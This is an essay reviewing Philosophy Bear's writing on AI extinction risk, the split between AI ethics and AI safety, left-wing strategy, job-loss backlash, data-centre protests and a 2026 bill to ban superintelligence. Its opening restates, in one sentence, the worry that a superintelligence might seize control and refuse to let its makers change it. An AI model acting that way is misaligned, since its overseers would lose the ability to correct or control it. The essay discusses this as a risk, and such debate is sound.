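Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI will gradually corrode democracy if it works exactly as intended, simply by strengthening the existing trend towards concentrated capital. Alignment wouldn't prevent this if it meant only that AI systems did what their owners wanted.

Philosophy Bear's case about extinction begins with the standard worry, quoted in *The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context*, that a badly designed superintelligence might seize control of its surroundings and refuse to let its makers change it. Its makers couldn't prevent this just by writing rules, for the same reason that nobody can word a safe wish for a genie.

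Early AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to write explicit rules for intelligence. Philosophy Bear repeats a joke that self-driving cars should be easy to program, since the rule is just "if the car is going to hit something, then don't". The difficulty is working out from a grid of coloured points in a camera whether the car is going to hit something. Lawyers cope with this difficulty by putting words like "reasonable" into statutes and leaving judges to decide how they apply. Social scientists use their data to test the same question in several slightly different ways and check whether the results agree.

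These comparisons make the problem look less hopeless than the genie does. Engineers eventually built cars that avoid obstacles, largely by training programs on examples, and people might teach a machine their values in a similar way. Philosophy Bear is pessimistic only about written rules, and says there are other approaches. Elsewhere they concede that alignment may need only a little nudge.

The post explains how a catastrophe could happen but doesn't show that one is likely. For extinction to happen, someone must also build a system powerful enough to overcome human resistance, its goals must conflict badly with human survival, and people must fail to notice or stop it in time. A trade unionist can reject all of these steps and still fear for members' jobs, while someone who finds them all plausible may expect the labour market to adjust as it has before.

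### Whether attention is zero-sum

The distraction critique assumes that concern about extinction uses up concern that would otherwise go to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were still much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

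This is strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or surveillance. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and no evidence about how a foundation divides its budget or a parliament its time. Müller and Spielkamp worry mostly about funders and officials, some of whom do rank causes by expected value. Money spent on alignment research can't also fund an investigation of a welfare algorithm, although an effective altruist funder might never have paid for that investigation.

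Attention to one danger can also help with another. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* notes that after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause in the most advanced AI work, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own version. They were sceptical of the letter's existential fears, but their version may have sped up the EU's AI Act. Its effect is uncertain because the Act was already well under way.

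Philosophy Bear thinks the old feud between AI ethics and AI safety is fading, as ethicists increasingly share the concerns of AI safety and safety people worry about social problems they used to play down. But Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that research in the two fields was still largely separate. These observations could both be correct, because campaigners from the two fields can sign the same letter long before their researchers start writing papers together.

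The two camps have some opponents in common. The journalist Lovely, in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, notes that the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that the same actions would broadly reduce both kinds of harm. That is plausible for laws that let outsiders inspect AI companies' systems or make the companies pay for the damage they cause. It is less plausible for a limit on the size of new models, which would not help a warehouse worker whom an existing system monitors all day.

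## How to build opposition, and how readers and the left responded

Around February 2025, Philosophy Bear published an essay on how people who worry about AI might win. It starts with the good news that AI ethics and AI safety people were drawing closer together, and that polls showed the public feared several dangers from AI and wanted more regulation. But governments increasingly wanted to speed AI up, and companies were cutting money for safety work and opposing serious regulation, though Philosophy Bear thought Anthropic was notably less bad than the others. That put the public and the experts on one side and governments and corporations on the other, as in the struggle over climate change.

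Philosophy Bear had campaigned on the left for a lifetime and knew how long such fights take. They said this one would be slow going "AT BEST", and thought there was probably not enough time for that.

### Waiting for a break

Philosophy Bear is counting on a "breaking event" to mobilise the public, one that breaks up existing political alliances and gives outsiders a chance. They think job loss is the most likely. The misuse of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might shock people sooner, and an economic crisis or a scandal unconnected with AI could also serve. Nobody can know when the event will come, so they want activists, lobbyists and intellectuals to be ready beforehand.

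Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, describe in more detail how job losses could build opposition to AI. If AI replaces workers quickly, some will need time to find new jobs and others will need long retraining. Many may not bother to retrain, because AI could take the next job before they are ready for it. Their anger would give unions in different countries a reason to act together, and small businesses that AI threatens may join them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope this would lead to an international ban on research into the most advanced AI. Workers would want the ban to protect their jobs, but it would also protect everyone from more dangerous systems.

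This depends on how quickly AI takes jobs. If it takes them gradually, there is no revolt, because some people find new work, those in power calm others with small concessions, and the rest blame themselves for not having learned new skills. But if it takes them too fast, there may be nobody left in a position to strike. The New Republic argues that AI is eliminating people's jobs before they can come to see themselves as a class and unionise. Office workers are among the least likely to think of themselves as labour, and they tend to do so only after they have lost their jobs.

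That is a good reason to organise early, as Philosophy Bear advises. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes a levy that would automatically enrol workers in a shared fund. Each worker could spend their share on things like union membership, training or legal help.

Sterri and Skjelbred also argue that if workers will rise up only after they have been hurt, people who want a ban may have reason to let automation continue or even speed it up. They admit that this is ethically dubious. They also recognize that workers would be unlikely to trust leaders who had done nothing to protect their jobs, so one group would have to speed up automation while another built the coalition, and the plan might fail if the public found out. People can follow Philosophy Bear's advice to prepare for a crisis without speeding up automation.

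Both versions could still fail if the backlash comes too late. Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that AI may become dangerous long before businesses use it widely enough to provoke one.

### How much to ask for

Philosophy Bear would prefer a pause in AGI research but worries that the movement has become too attached to that one demand. They attribute this partly to a scenario in which someone builds AGI, it rapidly makes itself far more capable, and it kills everyone unless its makers have a mathematically proven method of alignment. Half measures would be worth almost nothing in that scenario. Philosophy Bear thinks many others are possible, including some in which a small push in the right direction is enough, so they want campaigners to "take what we can get" at each stage and keep fighting for more.

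Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose argument Sterri and Skjelbred discuss, think small safety measures can make a ban less likely by preventing accidents that would alarm the public. If only a ban can save humanity, this is a serious objection to Philosophy Bear's approach. But if a modest law might be enough, it makes little sense to give it up and hope for a frightening accident, particularly since that accident might kill everyone.

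Philosophy Bear is least confident about China, a subject on which they say they lack expertise. In early 2025 they had the impression that attempts to contain China by restricting its access to chips weren't working, and they feared the response would be a race.

### Left against right

Philosophy Bear says "we're in a lot of trouble" if AI becomes a fight between left and right, and thinks it is almost inevitably becoming one. They refuse to hide their left-wing politics and talk like a conservative to prevent this, and they don't want conservatives in the movement to pose as leftists either. Philosophy Bear instead favours "supportive non-coordination", in which people on each side work honestly on what they believe in and support the others without merging with them. Philosophy Bear admits that this isn't a complete solution.

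When somebody asked on LessWrong why the AI safety movement hadn't turned to the left, one commenter replied that an alliance with the left would make AI safety a partisan cause and ruin the chances of passing safety laws. The commenter, who claimed to be more sympathetic to left-wing ideas than at least 80 per cent of that community, also predicted that well-meaning allies would ask safety campaigners to take sides on many unrelated controversies. The commenter thinks this habit of expanding one cause to include all the others was among the main reasons many movements of the 2010s failed.

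Supportive non-coordination answers the worry about unrelated causes fairly well. If Baptist ministers who oppose superintelligence never form a coalition with a trade union, they don't have to endorse its housing policy. The approach does much less about partisanship, because campaigners don't control whether the public sees an issue as partisan. If the most famous person warning about superintelligence is a socialist senator, many conservatives will see opposition to it as a socialist idea, whatever the ministers do. Coordination will also be needed eventually, because somebody has to write a bill that enough members of both parties will vote for.

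The two sides may also want different policies. Another argument in the same LessWrong discussion was that anyone who wants to stop AI research by international agreement should look for allies among progressives who distrust technology, because conservatives who distrust it will reject an international agreement. Conservatives might still support a national ban, but someone who fears a race with China, as Philosophy Bear does, would find it hard to give up the international agreement.

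### What readers wrote back

Readers of the Philosophy Bear newsletter asked more personal questions. In the "Ask Bear Anything" thread, Philosophy Bear gave cautious career advice and some encouragement to a reader who had been scared by the essays on job loss, telling them that "You can't live in fear" and that experience in an industry that later disappears is better than none.

A physics student wanted to go into AI safety research, partly because of Philosophy Bear's writing, and worried that a doctorate would take too long to be useful. Philosophy Bear suggested contacting as many potential supervisors as possible until one promised in advance to let the student extend the lab's research into alignment.

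A third reader blamed longtermism for significantly increasing the risk from AI. This reader argued that longtermists have encouraged people to see every delay in building superintelligence as a waste of resources that future generations could have used. They have also, in this reader's view, made people overrate dangers such as asteroids, which then become a reason to build superintelligence quickly. Müller and Spielkamp object that longtermism draws attention from present harms to extinction, whereas this reader thinks it makes extinction more likely.

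These few comments came from people who already followed the newsletter, so they aren't evidence of wider influence. The essay on strategy seems to have drawn no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Missing out or winning

The left's debate about AI grew much louder in 2026, and nothing suggests that Philosophy Bear was the cause. Kagan-Kans's article in Transformer opens by quoting Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated their role" in discussing humanity's long-range future. Kagan-Kans finds that the right pays more attention to AI. Some want to build it faster and others, around Steve Bannon, are hostile to it, but nearly all agree that the technology is real.

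Part of Kagan-Kans's explanation is that researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave universities for companies, which had the computing power they needed. The academics who remained were therefore more sceptical on average, and they are the ones left-wing writers listen to. Kagan-Kans thinks this makes the left passive, because people who expect a bubble to burst by itself see no need to organise against it. In autumn 2025, the magazine N+1 predicted that progress in AI would stall, a few weeks before the release of three much more capable models.

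Brian Merchant wrote the reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Merchant's evidence is that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, local coalitions have often stopped data centres, AI laws have had majority support in states like New York and California, and the public cheered the striking writers and actors in 2023. Merchant gives much of the credit to left-liberal critics and some to the AI executives who keep announcing that they will automate everyone's job. Merchant does not think AI is useless, and readily accepted in the Carnegie Endowment discussion that it can write code.

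Kagan-Kans and Merchant are mostly talking about different things. Kagan-Kans describes what left-wing intellectuals believe, while Merchant describes what left-wing campaigners have achieved. Those beliefs matter little when campaigning for a law that stops software from firing people, but they matter a good deal when campaigning for a ban on superintelligence.

In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy finds Merchant's case persuasive but mostly sides with the critics. Bracy's organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. Bracy thinks it matters little politically whether AGI is near, but that the left can't tell a moving story about a technology it has dismissed as unimportant. Progressives talk about "algorithmic bias", while Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley and religious leaders talk about children, work and what it means to be human. Bracy also complains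 that AI safety groups save their harshest criticism for groups like TechEquity.

Bracy went to a conference in New Orleans that the Future of Life Institute had organised for people from "Bernie to Bannon", and had never met 97 per cent of the people there. Over two days the attendees wrote a joint Pro-Human AI Declaration. This was closer cooperation than Philosophy Bear had asked for, and nobody had to change political sides, though a declaration is much easier to agree on than a law.

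Bregman compares left-wing AI sceptics with the climate deniers who first said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't causing it, then that it wouldn't be so bad. He says the sceptics have retreated in the same way, first saying that AI can't reason, then that no serious business uses it, then that the money is all a bubble. The comparison is fair to people who deny what AI can already do, but less fair to people who doubt the forecasts. Physics explains why more carbon dioxide warms the planet, but there is no comparable theory of how fast AI will improve.

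Bregman also rejects the pause that Philosophy Bear prefers. He argues that if California stops data centres, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas stops them, in Abu Dhabi. He wants governments to hire experts and test AI systems, countries to negotiate treaties, and Europe to build its own data centres quickly. His objection is strong against a ban in a single state or country, but weaker against an international pause, which would need the sort of treaty he is asking for.

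### The strategy in 2026

The first big public revolt against AI was about data centres, and it came before any mass job loss. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many projects as in the whole of 2025. According to Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026), seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre in their own community. In July people protested against data centres at the Capitol in Texas, the state where Bregman expected California's data centres to go.

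The revolt against data centres crosses party lines, as Philosophy Bear hoped opposition to AI would. But Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) that it obscures the growing power of the AI companies. A town can block a data centre without changing the systems the company builds. The issue also divides the workers whom Philosophy Bear's breaking event is supposed to unite. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides, since construction unions build the data centres.

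In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The ban would cover any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that the definition covers some models already on sale.

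The bill's supporters don't fit the line-up that Philosophy Bear described in 2025. Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had not endorsed it, but they were calling for more government oversight, and President Trump was resisting their calls. Companies can risk little by supporting a measure that is unlikely to pass. ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax for years, and Congress never passed it. Still, it is harder for a politician to dismiss a danger as left-wing scaremongering when the people building the technology are also warning about it.

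Philosophy Bear's fears about partisanship look better founded. The bill came from two of the best-known progressives in Congress, and Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that Sanders wanted it to be an election issue and said candidates had to start talking about superintelligence "now". That may be the quickest way to get politicians to take the subject seriously, but it could also lead voters to see it as one party's issue.
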